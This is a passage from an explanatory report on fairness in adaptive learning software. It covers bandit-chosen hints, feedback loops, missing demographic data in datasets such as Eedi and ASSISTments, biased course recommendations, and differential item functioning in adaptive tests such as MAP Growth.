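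A program can also treat students differently because of characteristics that have no effect on their results. Li and colleagues compared simulated students who differed only in such characteristics and measured the largest difference in their chances of getting a particular hint. After 250 students, this difference averaged 10 to 16 percentage points with two characteristics, depending on the scenario, and 64 to 87 points with ten. So one student might almost always get hint A and another almost always get hint B because, for example, they took different prerequisite courses, even though this made no difference to how they learned.

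These are differences between the most extreme pairs, so most pairs of students would differ less. Nine irrelevant yes-or-no characteristics give 512 possible combinations, about twice the number of students, so some are bound to look special by chance.

### A replay of real homework experiments

Li and colleagues used earlier experiments on ASSISTments, the mathematics platform with the three-in-a-row rule, to see which of these dangers arises with real students. The experiments had randomly assigned students to one of two versions of a homework assignment, which differed mainly in the help students got after a mistake. Li and colleagues drew students at random from the records, let each algorithm choose a version, and took the outcome from a real student with a similar past record who had done that version. The only student characteristic they used was the share of earlier problems answered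 correctly, which they divided into quarters.

In the first assignment, with 320 students, the version that was best on average was worse for students with the strongest past results. Only 38 students, or 12%, were in this group, because many strong students made no mistakes and never needed the help. The blind algorithm learned to give them the wrong version. The contextual algorithm raised their homework completion rate by about 4.4 percentage points. The other three groups got their best version slightly less often, but this lowered the overall completion rate by less than half a percentage point.

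Here the rare group that the blind algorithm harmed was the highest-performing one. In the second assignment, with 129 students, the algorithm failed the lowest-performing group, which was not rare. That group made up 26% of the students, about the same share as each of the others. Being rare and being under-served are therefore different problems. A blind bandit neglects any students who are outnumbered and need something different. Children from poor families may be a small minority on a national platform but nearly all the students in a particular school, and a bandit that learned only from that school would adapt to them.

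Knowing more about students sometimes helped every group. When Li and colleagues counted only quick completion as success in the first assignment, the two versions looked almost equally good on average, so the blind algorithm had trouble telling them apart. The difference was large within most quarters, and the contextual algorithm found it faster even though it had more to learn.

The replay can't show how common such cases are, because Li and colleagues deliberately picked assignments in which results depended on both the version and the student's past record.

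### Feedback for a million students

A much larger study suggests that they may be uncommon, at least for hints. For *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues worked with CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free online science courses for middle and high schools. When a student gets a question wrong, the program shows one of several kinds of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, and asks the student to try again. For several months, the program picked the help at random, so the researchers could compare the different kinds fairly, using data from about a million students.

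They first trained a blind bandit, which chose the help that worked best on average for each question. In a live test with more than 166,000 practice sessions, it did better than random choice in all six courses. In biology, it raised the share of correct second attempts from 58.5% to 68.3%.

They then asked whether some students would do better with different help. For each of 7,548 "assistance actions" (7,458 in the paper's tables), they used a statistical model to predict which students would do better with that action than with the one that was best on average. The model used 20 pieces of information, including the student's estimated ability, response times and past success. Personalising significantly improved second attempts for three actions and the student's estimated ability at the end of the session for one. It did not significantly change the share of students who completed the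 session, or a combined score of second attempts and ability, for any action.

Even so, students did not all benefit equally. On the measure of final ability, the effect of about 8% of the actions depended on the student's prior ability. But a hint that helps weaker students by 15 points and stronger ones by 5 may still be the best hint for both. Personalising helps only if the best choice differs between students, as in Li and colleagues' third scenario.

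The study leaves this question largely open for under-served students. None of the 20 pieces of information was demographic, so the researchers could not have discovered whether, for example, students learning English need different help. Rare groups would be hard to study even in this data, because the researchers required a minimum of 100 records for each action, and 100 records would include only about five from a group that makes up 5% of students. Most of the questions also tested recall of facts, and Schmucker and colleagues think differences between students may matter more for questions that require deeper understanding.

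Some evidence suggests that personalising helps more with the choice of exercises. In *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems*, De Kerpel, Thuy and Benoit (2026) tested contextual Thompson sampling on past ASSISTments data and found that the average gain in skill was 15.2% higher than with the blind version. However, they measured the gain by the change in a Bayesian knowledge tracing estimate, not by testing the students. The simulations of slow learners showed that such estimates can rise faster than a student's actual knowledge.

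In *Sequencing Educational Content Using Diversity Aware Bandits*, Botta, Segal and Gal had demographic data from the mathematics platform Eedi. Giving their contextual bandit each student's age, gender and whether the student was financially disadvantaged did not improve its performance. But the bandit's task was to identify the one question in ten that a student had answered correctly, so the experiment measured prediction rather than learning. It also included only the 50 most active students in each dataset, who are unlikely to be typical of disadvantaged students.

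### How early choices shape later data

A bandit algorithm's choices determine what it can learn later. If hint A works for 60% of a small group, there is a 9% chance that at most one of the first five members to see it will succeed. If that happens, the algorithm will show the hint less often, and in a small group it may take a long time to gather enough evidence to correct the mistake.

The order in which students arrive can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues point out that struggling students may do their homework later than others. By the time they log in, a blind bandit may have settled on whatever suited the students who started early.

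A single student's record can also create a feedback loop. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated a program that estimates a student's ability after each answer and sets the next exercise at that level. They assumed that students learn most from exercises that match their true ability. All students started with the same average ability, but for a fifth of them, the program marked 5% of correct answers as wrong, as an automatic grader might if it mistook unusual English for a misunderstanding. These errors lower the estimate, so the student gets easier exercises and learns less.

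After 100 exercises, average ability had risen from 0.5 to 0.922 for most students, but only to 0.884 for those affected by the marking errors, about 9% less growth. When the program marked 15% of the affected students' correct answers as wrong, they reached only 0.774.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **How the program estimates ability.** With a neural network in place of the simple estimator, the affected students still got easier exercises, but they learned no less than the others until the error rate reached about 15%.
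- **How students learn.** The gap at a 5% error rate shrank from 0.038 to 0.008 when students could still learn from exercises at the wrong level, at a quarter of the normal speed.
- **How often the grader is wrong.** Kamalov and colleagues gave three small language models 40 correct answers, each in standard English and in a version with typical second-language errors. One model rejected two of the second-language versions, and the others rejected none. The 5% figure therefore rests on two answers, and the difference is not statistically significant.

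A wrong starting estimate did little damage in this simulation because the program corrected it within a few dozen exercises. The harm came from a recurring error, which suggests that one inaccurate diagnostic test matters less than a grader that incorrectly scores the same student every week.

Kamalov and colleagues also tried choosing exercises by Thompson sampling, to see whether more experimentation would break the loop. It halved the gap, from 0.038 to 0.019, but only because the other students' results fell further than those of the affected students. Both groups learned less than before, with the affected students ending at 0.836 and the others at 0.856.

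Another loop arises when developers retrain a recommender on data that its own recommendations helped to produce. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a general overview, describes how this loop can give disadvantaged users steadily worse recommendations. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated the loop for several common algorithms. Popular items became more dominant with each round, and the effect was generally stronger for users in the minority group. They did not simulate education, where a teacher or a fixed syllabus may limit what the software can change.

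Evidence from real students supports one part of the cycle, that those who leave more data get more out of recommendations. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week randomised trial in Freadom, an Indian app for children learning to read English. Some children saw stories that editors had picked for their grade, while others saw stories chosen using their own reading history and that of similar children. Personalisation raised use of the section showing these stories by about 60% and use of the whole app by about 14%.

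Heavy users gained more than light users, and children with unusual tastes gained more than those who liked popular stories. So personalising helped a rare group that the editors had neglected, provided the app had enough data on each child. But the trial included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, because the method works badly with less data. A child who rarely gets to use her mother's phone might never reach that number. The trial also measured only use of the app, so it doesn't show whether the children's reading improved.

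Exercise recommenders have the same problem with students who leave few records. According to *NR4DER* (2025), which proposes a new recommendation method, existing methods favour active students and perform poorly for inactive ones.

### Unequal recommendations of courses and universities

Recommendations can matter more when they are about which course to take or where to study. University course recommenders usually learn from past enrolments, which reflect old stereotypes. If few women took programming courses, the software will seldom suggest programming to women, few will enrol, and next year's data will look the same.

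Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis (2021), in *FaiREO*, give a definition of equal opportunity that would interrupt this. For each course $j$ and student group $p$, they require that

$$\frac{n_p^{(j)}}{n^{(j)}} \approx x_{j,p}$$

where $n^{(j)}$ is the number of students to whom the system recommends the course, $n_p^{(j)}$ is the number of those who belong to the group, and $x_{j,p}$ is the group's fair share. By default, this is its share of the student body. If women make up 30% of students, they should receive about 30% of the recommendations for each course.

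In tests with data from the University of Minnesota and with synthetic data, Polyzou and colleagues made recommendations much more equal in this sense, but this lowered their quality somewhat. They measured quality by the scores that the original recommender gave each course for each student. If those scores come from biased enrolments, part of the apparent loss may be a departure from past enrolment patterns. But a system that enforces fixed shares may suggest courses that a student has good reasons not to want.

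Recommendations can be unequal between individual learners, not just between groups. *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations* (2020) compared ten algorithms on a real online course platform and rated their suggestions against seven educational principles. It found that the suggested courses met these principles systematically better for some learners than for others.

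Language models can give unequal advice even without enrolment data, because they may have learned stereotypes from text. Researchers usually test this by describing invented students who differ in one respect. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), models rated students for graduation planning on a four-point scale. Low-income students scored 0.59 points lower than students whose background was not mentioned, and affluent students scored 0.39 points higher. These figures are for prompts with very little other information, where the bias was most pronounced. First-generation and immigrant students, who also tend to be under-served, were treated slightly favourably overall.

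Older models showed similar patterns by social class. *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 was 30% less likely to recommend a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree to disadvantaged students than to privileged ones. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a Mistral model recommended universities with a 41% lower reputation score to students described as lower class than to those described as upper class. Cheaper and more accessible universities may be sensible suggestions for a student with little money, but according to the paper, the model left out prestigious ones even though many offer scholarships.

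Some differences in recommendations do not follow stereotypes. *From Interests to Insights* (2024) tested a language-model course adviser with pairs of questions that differed only in the student's stated race, sex or sexuality. Many courses appeared more often for one version than for the other. Because the differences did not match common prejudices, the paper attributes them to the model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. A student who mentions that she is a woman may still see different courses for no good reason, just as the simulated students' hints depended on irrelevant characteristics.

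## Which students are missing from the data?

A system that learns from earlier students can learn only about those whose answers were recorded. To check whether it serves two groups equally well, an auditor also needs a record of which students belong to each group. A *representation gap* exists when a group is missing or scarce in the data that developers use to build or check a system, or when the data has no label identifying the group. Nobody can then tell how well the system serves those students.

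### Four ways to be invisible

Mateo goes to a remote school with a poor internet connection. His class does fractions on paper and he never uses an adaptive program, so developers have no data on him. If the school gets a better connection next year, he will start on software fitted to students at better-equipped schools. Baker and Hawn give several reasons why whole schools are missing from the data: some rural districts are expensive for researchers to reach, some urban districts restrict research on their students, and some schools are too poor to keep good records. Researchers also leave some schools out. *Coasting Through Class* (2026), which analyses about 3 million actions by 1,431 ASSISTments students in 17 American states, excludes schools that did not use the platform regularly in class.

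Aisha's parents pick fruit, and she changes schools three times a year. She has answered only 35 questions on Eedi. Eedi's public dataset comes from a 2020 competition and excludes students who had answered fewer than 50 questions (Wang, Lamb and colleagues, 2020, *Instructions and Guide for Diagnostic Questions*). The main training set still has 118,971 students, with about 133 answers each. The rule is understandable, because it is hard to test predictions on a student with hardly any answers. But a model could be poor at judging students like Aisha, and a test on this dataset would not reveal it. Another part of the competition required 50 answers from a fixed set of questions, which left only 4,918 students in the training data.

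Daniel gets free school meals and has answered hundreds of questions, but his school never told the platform about the meals. Developers can train a model on his answers, but they can't include him in any comparison between poorer and richer students. In the ASSISTments data, many students have no label showing whether they get free or reduced-price lunch, receive special education or are learning English. *Coasting Through Class* points out that reporting practices differ between states.

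Leilani is Native Hawaiian, but the ASSISTments data label her ethnicity as "Other", a category that also covers American Indian and Asian students. Together they make up 6.57% of the sample, or about 94 students. If the program worked badly for a few Native Hawaiians and well for everyone else in the category, the average for "Other" would look fine. Baker and Hawn object for the same reason to larger categories such as "Asian American", which covers families from Japan, Cambodia and India. They say many educational datasets are now large enough to split such categories, if someone had collected finer labels.

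### Which groups have researchers studied?

Baker and Hawn reviewed the evidence on algorithmic bias in education up to 2021. Most of the studies they found compared students by race, gender or nationality. They suspect this was partly for convenience, since American institutions often collect census categories and usually know which country a student is in. Nearly all the studies involved researchers working in the United States.

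Even within these categories, some groups were almost absent. Only one study reported results for indigenous students. It used data on all of a university's undergraduates, more than 14,000 people, but only 44 were indigenous, and its models performed erratically for those students. Suppose a model predicts graduation correctly for 80% of students. With 14,000 students, the usual margin of error on that figure is under 1 percentage point. With 44, it is about 12 points, so the model could be much less accurate for indigenous students, or somewhat more accurate, and the researchers could not tell.

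Baker and Hawn call a bias "known" once researchers have established that it exists, where it occurs and whom it affects. They divide "unknown" bias into two kinds. In the first, nobody has checked whether a group is affected, as with religious minorities. In the second, researchers know that algorithms can disadvantage a group, but not how this happens in a particular kind of software. For example, if a study shows that essay-scoring software underrates Arabic speakers, a developer of mathematics exercises has reason to check for bias against them but doesn't know what form it might take.

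In a later chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee updated the count, partly from a public list that the Penn Center for Learning Analytics maintains:

| Students compared by | Studies | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 16, all in the US | Usually less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, but often by less in newer studies |
| Gender | 12 in the US, 5 elsewhere | Inconsistent |
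| Socioeconomic status | 5 in the US, 1 in Chile | Less accurate for poorer students in four of the US studies; more accurate for public-school students in Chile |
| Parents' education | 5 | Differences in both directions |
| Native language | 4 | Worse for non-native speakers in three |
| Disability | 2 | Some inaccuracies in both |
| City or countryside | 2 | One found a difference, one did not |
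| Military family | 1 | Less accurate |
| Religion, age, migrant workers' children, transgender status, sexual orientation | 0 | |

Newer studies on race find smaller effects, perhaps because researchers used to leave small differences unpublished or because they now examine a wider range of software. Either way, the early literature may have made the typical gap look larger than it is.

Most of these studies cover predictions of dropout or grades, or the automatic scoring of essays and speech, and few cover software that chooses a student's next exercise. Audits of Bayesian knowledge tracing for demographic bias appeared in 2024 and 2025, and *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended them to four neural-network models.

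The evidence on language is also narrow. All four studies in the table used language-based tasks, such as writing essays or spelling, so they provide little evidence of how a student still learning English fares in an algebra program.

In one of the two studies on disability, Loukina and Buzick (2017, cited by Baker and Hawn) tested software that scores spoken English. It was much less accurate for students who seemed to the test administrators to have a speech impairment but had not asked for special arrangements. Students who had asked for arrangements because of a speech impairment did not have this problem. An auditor who relied on requests to identify students with speech impairments would therefore have missed the students whom the software misjudged.

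Disability labels are often crude as well. Dang and colleagues' second dataset, from Britain's Open University, records disability only as yes or no. Of the 3,965 students in the test set, 327 are marked as disabled, with about seven answers each. A blind student and a student with dyslexia get the same label, though they are likely to have different difficulties with a program. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024), in *The Ethics of AI in Education*, describe the related danger of building a model from neurotypical learners' data and then using it for neurodivergent learners.

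There is even less evidence from low-income countries. The gender studies from outside the United States and Europe come from Chile and Australia, neither of which is a low-income country. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tests language models with profiles of Indian and American students, including some with disabilities, but it audits generated explanations, not knowledge tracing.

### Does a model built for one population work for another?

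A program built on data from city schools may misjudge students at other kinds of schools. Researchers can get some idea of this risk by training a model on one population and testing it on another. They then compare its accuracy on the second population with its accuracy for new students from the first.

In *Population validity for educational data mining models*, Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) built software to detect boredom, confusion, frustration and concentration from students' actions in ASSISTments. They used data from urban, suburban and rural students in the north-eastern United States. A detector trained mainly on one of these populations did not work well for the others. A detector trained on all three could be used more widely, but it still worked less well for rural students than for the rest. According to Baker and Hawn, it was also less accurate for each population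 than a detector trained on that population alone.

Race and poverty do not easily explain the result, because the rural students resembled the suburban students in race and the urban students in socioeconomic status.

Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) ran a similar study on a much larger scale and got a different result. They trained emotion detectors on data from 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform over a school year, and grouped the students by their use of the platform and by demographic features. Detectors trained on one group worked about as well for the others, and separate detectors for each group were only slightly better than a general one. The larger sample may have helped, and the groups may have differed less than those in Ocumpaugh and colleagues' study. The result still shows that a model trained on one group can work for another.

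The other transfer studies that Baker and Hawn review are similarly mixed:

- Samei and colleagues (2015) trained models to recognise features of the questions asked in class. Models from urban classrooms worked just as well in non-urban ones, and vice versa.
- Yudelson and colleagues (2014) compared schools with high, medium and low shares of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch. Models trained at schools with few poor students worked equally well at schools with many. Models trained at the poorer schools worked slightly less well elsewhere.
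- Baker, Berning and Gowda (2020) predicted high-school graduation and SAT scores. Accuracy fell moderately when they trained a model on students from military families and tested it on others, or the other way round.

Yudelson and colleagues' result goes against the common worry that software built for richer students will fail poorer ones. But they compared schools rather than individual students, so a poor child at a rich school could still fare differently.

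Differences between countries seem to matter more. Ogan and colleagues (2015) used the way students sought help to predict how much they learned, with data from the Philippines, Costa Rica and the United States. Each country's model was most accurate for that country's own students. Li and colleagues (2021) used students' backgrounds to predict test scores in 65 countries. A model trained on American students was highly accurate for students in other rich countries but less accurate in less developed ones. A program exported unchanged may therefore be less accurate in its new country, though students' backgrounds may vary more in meaning from country to country than their answers to exercises do.

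*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) cites a study in which the predictions of Bayesian knowledge tracing were generally stable from year to year. Large, sudden changes in the student population could make them less reliable, for example if a state buys a program for all its schools after years in which only a few enthusiastic teachers used it.

### The missing poverty labels in Eedi

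The Eedi dataset shows how much can depend on students like Daniel, whose answers are recorded but whose poverty is not. It labels some students as eligible or not eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, which is extra funding for disadvantaged pupils in England. Dang and colleagues used this label to check whether models predict poorer students' answers less accurately. Of the 23,795 students in their test set, 1,702 are labelled eligible and 5,085 not eligible, so eligibility is known for 6,787 students, or about 29%.

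Students with a poverty label are not a random sample. They have about 172 answers each in the test set, while the others have roughly 114. They got 58% of questions right, compared with 64% for the three-quarters of students whose gender is recorded. Wang and colleagues do not explain why some students have no poverty label. One likely reason is that Eedi has users around the world, and a student outside Britain cannot be eligible for a British benefit. If some British schools supplied the information and others did not, the label might be missing for every student at some schools.

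The gap makes it impossible to know what share of the test set's poor students the audit covers. The 1,702 students labelled as poor would be half of the total if 10% of the unlabelled students are poor, but only a fifth if 40% are.

It also makes the size of any prediction gap uncertain. Suppose a model predicts 70% of answers correctly for labelled poor students and 72% for the other labelled students, and that a quarter of the unlabelled students are poor, as among the labelled ones. The table gives two possibilities for the unlabelled students, with invented figures:

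| Students | Poor | Not poor | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 70% | 72% | 2 |
| Unlabelled, case A | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| All students, case A | 70.7% | 71.3% | 0.6 |
| Unlabelled, case B | 64% | 71% | 7 |
| All students, case B | 65.7% | 71.3% | 5.6 |

An auditor would report a gap of 2 points in both cases, although the true gap is almost ten times as large in case B as in case A. Adding more labelled students of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the true gap. Dang and colleagues found somewhat less accurate predictions for the poorer labelled students, but they acknowledge that their audit is partial and that "the missingness may itself be biased".

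Eligibility for free or reduced-price meals is also an imperfect proxy for poverty, as Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues note in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*. A child whose parents earn slightly too much to qualify counts as not poor. If many such children have the same difficulties as those who qualify, the audit will understate the gap between the two groups.

Labels that change over time can also mislead an audit. Schools aim to teach English language learners enough English that they no longer need the label. Suppose a program helps half of these students become fluent by June. An auditor who compares groups by their June labels will count only the other half as English learners, so the program may appear to serve English learners badly even though it helped many of them become fluent.

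### Should platforms collect demographic data?

Checking whether a program fails poor or disabled students requires knowing which students they are. Baker, Hawn and Lee argue that privacy rules increasingly make this harder. In the United States, for example, a researcher may need parents' consent for a study that collects demographic data but not for one that doesn't. The easiest choice is to leave out the data, but then researchers can't check for bias. Baker, Hawn and Lee warn that stricter privacy laws under consideration in many countries could make bias impossible to detect.

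Companies have their own reasons to avoid the question. A firm that publishes a flaw in its product risks bad publicity, lawsuits and losing customers to a competitor that never looked for flaws. Baker, Hawn and Lee therefore want governments to require companies to collect the necessary data, with safeguards, and to publish checks for bias once a program has more than perhaps 1,000 active users. In return, companies that follow the security rules would get some protection from liability.

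There is also a strong case for privacy. The public Eedi files give each student's month of birth, gender where available, poverty status where known, and a number for their class. In a class of 30 students born in the same school year, nearly three in ten would typically have a combination of gender and birth month that no classmate shares. Anyone who worked out which class a number referred to could then learn whether a particular child was poor. Students in small groups are the easiest to identify, and auditors also know least about these groups. Baker, Hawn and Lee concede that perfect security is hard to maintain even when a company follows best practice. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) names the personal information in student records as a major barrier to open datasets.

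Collecting demographic data does not ensure that anyone uses it to look for bias. Baker and Hawn cite Paquette and colleagues' (2020) survey of research in educational data mining. In about half of the papers that analysed demographic data, the researchers used it to make predictions without checking how well the model worked for each group. A model that uses race or poverty in this way may predict a worse outcome for a student because of her background. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues conclude that using demographic data to check a model does more for fairness than using it as an input. A parent can reasonably refuse to supply the information if she distrusts how a company will use it.

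Much of the privacy risk comes from publishing detailed records, which an audit does not require. A company could compare its predictions for poor students and other students internally and publish only the results. It would still have to hold data on which students are poor. Baker, Hawn and Lee also say that a valid analysis must account for each student's class and school, so the company would have to keep some identifying details.

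Some researchers try to detect bias without data on demographic groups. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Proroković, Persson and Snoek (2025) applied their tool for this to an algorithm that assigned risk scores to Dutch college students between 2012 and 2023. The tool detected a disparity between students with a non-European migration background and other students. This is encouraging, but investigators already knew about the disparity. Without that knowledge, it would be harder to tell which group a suspicious pattern corresponded to, and Proroković and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts.

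Another approach is to guess the missing labels. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026) describes a method called FairWISA, which infers substitute group labels and then retrains the model to reduce unfairness between the inferred groups. If the guesses are wrong for the students whose group is hardest to infer, the method may protect the wrong people. It also protects privacy less than it seems to, because a company that correctly infers which children are poor then has information their parents may have chosen to withhold.

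### Is it enough to balance the data?

One way to address a representation gap is to include more students from the missing groups. Baker and Hawn report that training a model on a diverse sample seems to help in some cases. They recommend recruiting extra students from small groups, or pooling records from several universities so that a sample of 44 indigenous students grows to several hundred. Researchers don't yet have a general rule for how many students are enough.

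Recruiting more students is slow and expensive, so developers often rebalance the data they have. They may copy the records of a small group (oversampling) or give each of its records more weight, as Kizilcec and Lee suggest. But copying the 44 indigenous students' records ten times produces 440 records of the same 44 people. If those students are unusually strong, the copies will make the model overestimate other indigenous students even more.

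*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Rzepka, who used data from more than 52,000 online learners to predict during a session whether a student would drop out. Rzepka checked three types of model for bias by gender, first language, parents' education and reading environment at home. Neither oversampling minority groups nor building a separate model for each group reduced the bias, and both could make it worse for some groups. In a study of automated scoring reviewed by Baker and Hawn, Loukina and colleagues (2019) also found that using separate models for test-takers from six countries led to more bias than using one model for everyone. Separate models sometimes help, as an emotion detector built for rural students did, but developers cannot assume that they will.

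Dang and colleagues tried a more specific kind of reweighting. They gave an answer from group $g$ with result $y$ (correct or incorrect) a weight proportional to

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of all answers, $P(y)$ is the share of answers with that result and $P(g,y)$ is the share with both. In the labelled part of the Eedi test set, poor students gave 53% of their answers correctly, compared with 58% overall. The formula would therefore give their correct answers a weight of about 1.10 and their incorrect ones about 0.88. After weighting, both groups appear to answer equally well, so the model has less reason to associate poverty with failure. But the poor students' share of the data does not change, and neither does the amount of information about them. The weights left the prediction gap practically unchanged in all four models. Dang and colleagues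 suspect that the cause lies in thinner or less reliable data on some groups, which weighting cannot repair.

Equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy either. Kizilcec and Lee cite a study of dropout from online courses by Gardner and colleagues (2019) as evidence that models trained mostly on men make less accurate predictions for women. But Baker and Hawn report that, in the same study, the disadvantage for women was smaller in courses where 50–80% of students were men and larger in courses where fewer than 45% were. A shortage of women in the data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Doroudi and Brunskill's pooled model still disadvantaged slow learners, even though its data included roughly equal numbers of fast and slow learners.

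More data also cannot correct labels that are wrong for one group. Baker and Hawn cite a study by Okur and colleagues (2018) in which American coders made systematic errors when judging Turkish students' emotions from their faces. If more Turkish students were added to that dataset and labelled the same way, the model would learn from more of the same errors.

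## How can an adaptive test misjudge what a student knows?

Gaps in the data can lead a program to misjudge a student, and so can an initial test that is harder for some groups than for others. The program's first estimate of a student often comes from another company's test. According to NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026), between 8.5 and 9.2 million American students take the maths version of its adaptive test, MAP Growth, each term. More than 30 providers of learning materials, including Khan Academy and IXL, connect their products to it, typically using the scores to place students without testing them again. An error in one test can therefore affect a student's placement in several programs.

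### How the test chooses its questions

MAP Growth rests on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place students' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest of these, the one-parameter or Rasch model, a student of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

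NWEA multiplies these units by 10 and adds 200 to get its published scores. A student with a score of 205 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 205, a 73% chance at 195 and a 27% chance at 215.

NWEA includes new questions in ordinary tests and estimates each one's difficulty from the answers of at least 1,000 students. During a test, the program selects questions whose difficulty is close to its current estimate of the student's ability. A correct answer raises the estimate and leads to a harder question, and a wrong answer does the reverse. The program gives priority to questions from the student's own grade, but gives a struggling student more questions from lower grades. After about 40 questions, the final score is essentially the ability level that makes the student's answers most probable.

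Two students can get comparable scores without seeing any of the same questions, but only if each question is equally hard for every group of students. NWEA notes that this equal difficulty is a property of the model, and that developers have to check whether it holds for real estimates.

### When a question is harder for one group

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability. For example, a wordy maths question may be harder for students who are still learning English, even if they know the maths.

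Suppose Rosa, an English learner starting sixth grade, has a true maths ability of 207, and wordy questions are 0.5 units, or 5 points, harder for English learners than the recorded difficulty. On a wordy question rated 207, Rosa's chance of a correct answer is 38% instead of 50%.

If every question is wordy, the test will underestimate her ability by 5 points. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 0.5 to every difficulty has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 from her ability. The program gives her easier questions until she gets about half of them right, which happens at 202. Her answers look like those of a student who knows less maths, so more questions of the same kind will not correct the error. If two in five questions are wordy, the average extra difficulty is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units, and her score will be about 205.

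NWEA recommends that schools treat sixth-graders who score below 204 in the autumn as likely to need intensive help with maths. Rosa would fall below this line with a score of 202, but not with 205 or her true 207. The line rises to 209 by winter, so 5 points correspond to several months of progress for students at this level.

A program that starts from the lower score will give Rosa easier work. If its exercises contain little text, she will get 62% of them right instead of the predicted 50%, and the program may soon detect the error. If they are as wordy as the test, she will get the predicted 50% right, so her results won't reveal that she is practising easier maths because of her English. Knowledge tracing can also mistake reading difficulties for gaps in maths. Later tests may overstate her progress, because her maths score will rise as her English improves, even if she learns no more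 maths than her classmates.

Short tests carry an extra risk because a student can get an unusually high share of wordy questions by chance. Suppose two in five questions in the pool are wordy and the program picks without regard to wording. In a ten-question placement test, a student has about a one in six chance of getting six or more wordy questions, which would lower her score by at least 3 points. In a 40-question test, the chance of getting at least the same proportion is below 1%. A longer test makes the error more predictable, but the error still averages 2 points for every ten questions.

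### How developers look for DIF

Developers compare students from two groups who have the same overall score. The usual method for questions marked right or wrong, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, calculates

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_m R_r W_f / N_m}{\sum_m R_f W_r / N_m}, \qquad D = -2.35 \ln \alpha$$

At each score level $m$, $R_r$ and $W_r$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the reference group (usually the majority), $R_f$ and $W_f$ are the same counts for the group of interest, and $N_m$ is the total of all four. A negative $D$ means the question is harder for the group of interest. By convention, the size of $D$, ignoring its sign, is negligible below 1, moderate from 1 up to 1.5, and large at 1.5 or more.

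Suppose 100 native speakers and 100 English learners have the same overall score, and 60 of the native speakers get a question right. If 48 of the English learners get it right, $D$ is −1.14, which counts as a moderate difference. If 50 do, $D$ is −0.95, which the developer treats as negligible.

Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 3 Test Fairness* gives results for the adaptive tests that several American states use to assess their schools. The table adds up its 2023–24 figures for all grades. It shows the share of checked questions that had moderate or large DIF in each direction:

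| Group | English: harder for the group | English: easier | Maths: harder for the group | Maths: easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 13.3% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Students with an individual plan for a disability | 6.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 2.6% |
| Poorer students | 3.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Black students | 6.8% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Native American students | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

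The first three rows compare each group with all other students, and the last two with white students. Smarter Balanced describes the number of flagged questions as relatively small, and large DIF is rare. For English learners, it affected 1.4% of the English questions and 1.1% of the maths questions. But for English learners, disabled students and poorer students, far more questions were harder than easier. Some of this may be legitimate in the English test, since it is supposed to measure knowledge of English, but that explanation is less convincing for maths.

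The flagged maths questions alone would make English learners' scores only slightly too low. If each flagged question was about 0.55 units harder or easier for English learners and all the other questions were fair, the error would be about 0.03 units, or 0.3 points on NWEA's scale.

However, nobody can tell from these figures whether the other questions are fair. The procedure matches students on their overall scores, so it can find only questions that are unusually hard for a group compared with the rest of the test. If every question were wordy, none would show DIF. If two in five were wordy, Rosa's score would be 0.2 units too low, and developers would compare her with native speakers who know less maths than she does. The wordy questions would then seem only 0.3 units harder for English learners, which gives a $D$ of −0.7. Every question would pass, even though the test would underestimate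 Rosa by 2 points.

### Why small groups escape detection

Native American students make up about 1% of those who take the Smarter Balanced tests. About two-thirds of the English questions (66%) and 77% of the maths questions had been answered by too few of them to be checked for differential item functioning (DIF). The shares for English learners were 38% and 54%. These were close to the shares for the comparison of girls with boys, so many questions lacked enough data for any comparison.

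If a group makes up about 1% of students, a question tried out on 1,000 students would reach about ten of its members. Even if the question were 0.5 units harder for them, a standard significance test would detect this only about 12% of the time. It would do so about 42% of the time with 50 students from the group, and almost always with 500. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) reports similarly uncertain results from a university-level test. Three questions showed moderate differential item functioning by race, meaning that their difficulty differed between racial groups for students of similar ability, but none of the differences was statistically significant and two of them favoured the group of interest.

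*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) notes that different methods can disagree about whether the same question has significant differential item functioning (DIF). In *Dependencies in Item-Adaptive CAT Data and Differential Item Functioning Detection*, Kaptur, Kern and colleagues (2024) argue that traditional methods of detecting DIF are ineffective for adaptive tests because the data have a layered structure, and they propose a method that accounts for it.

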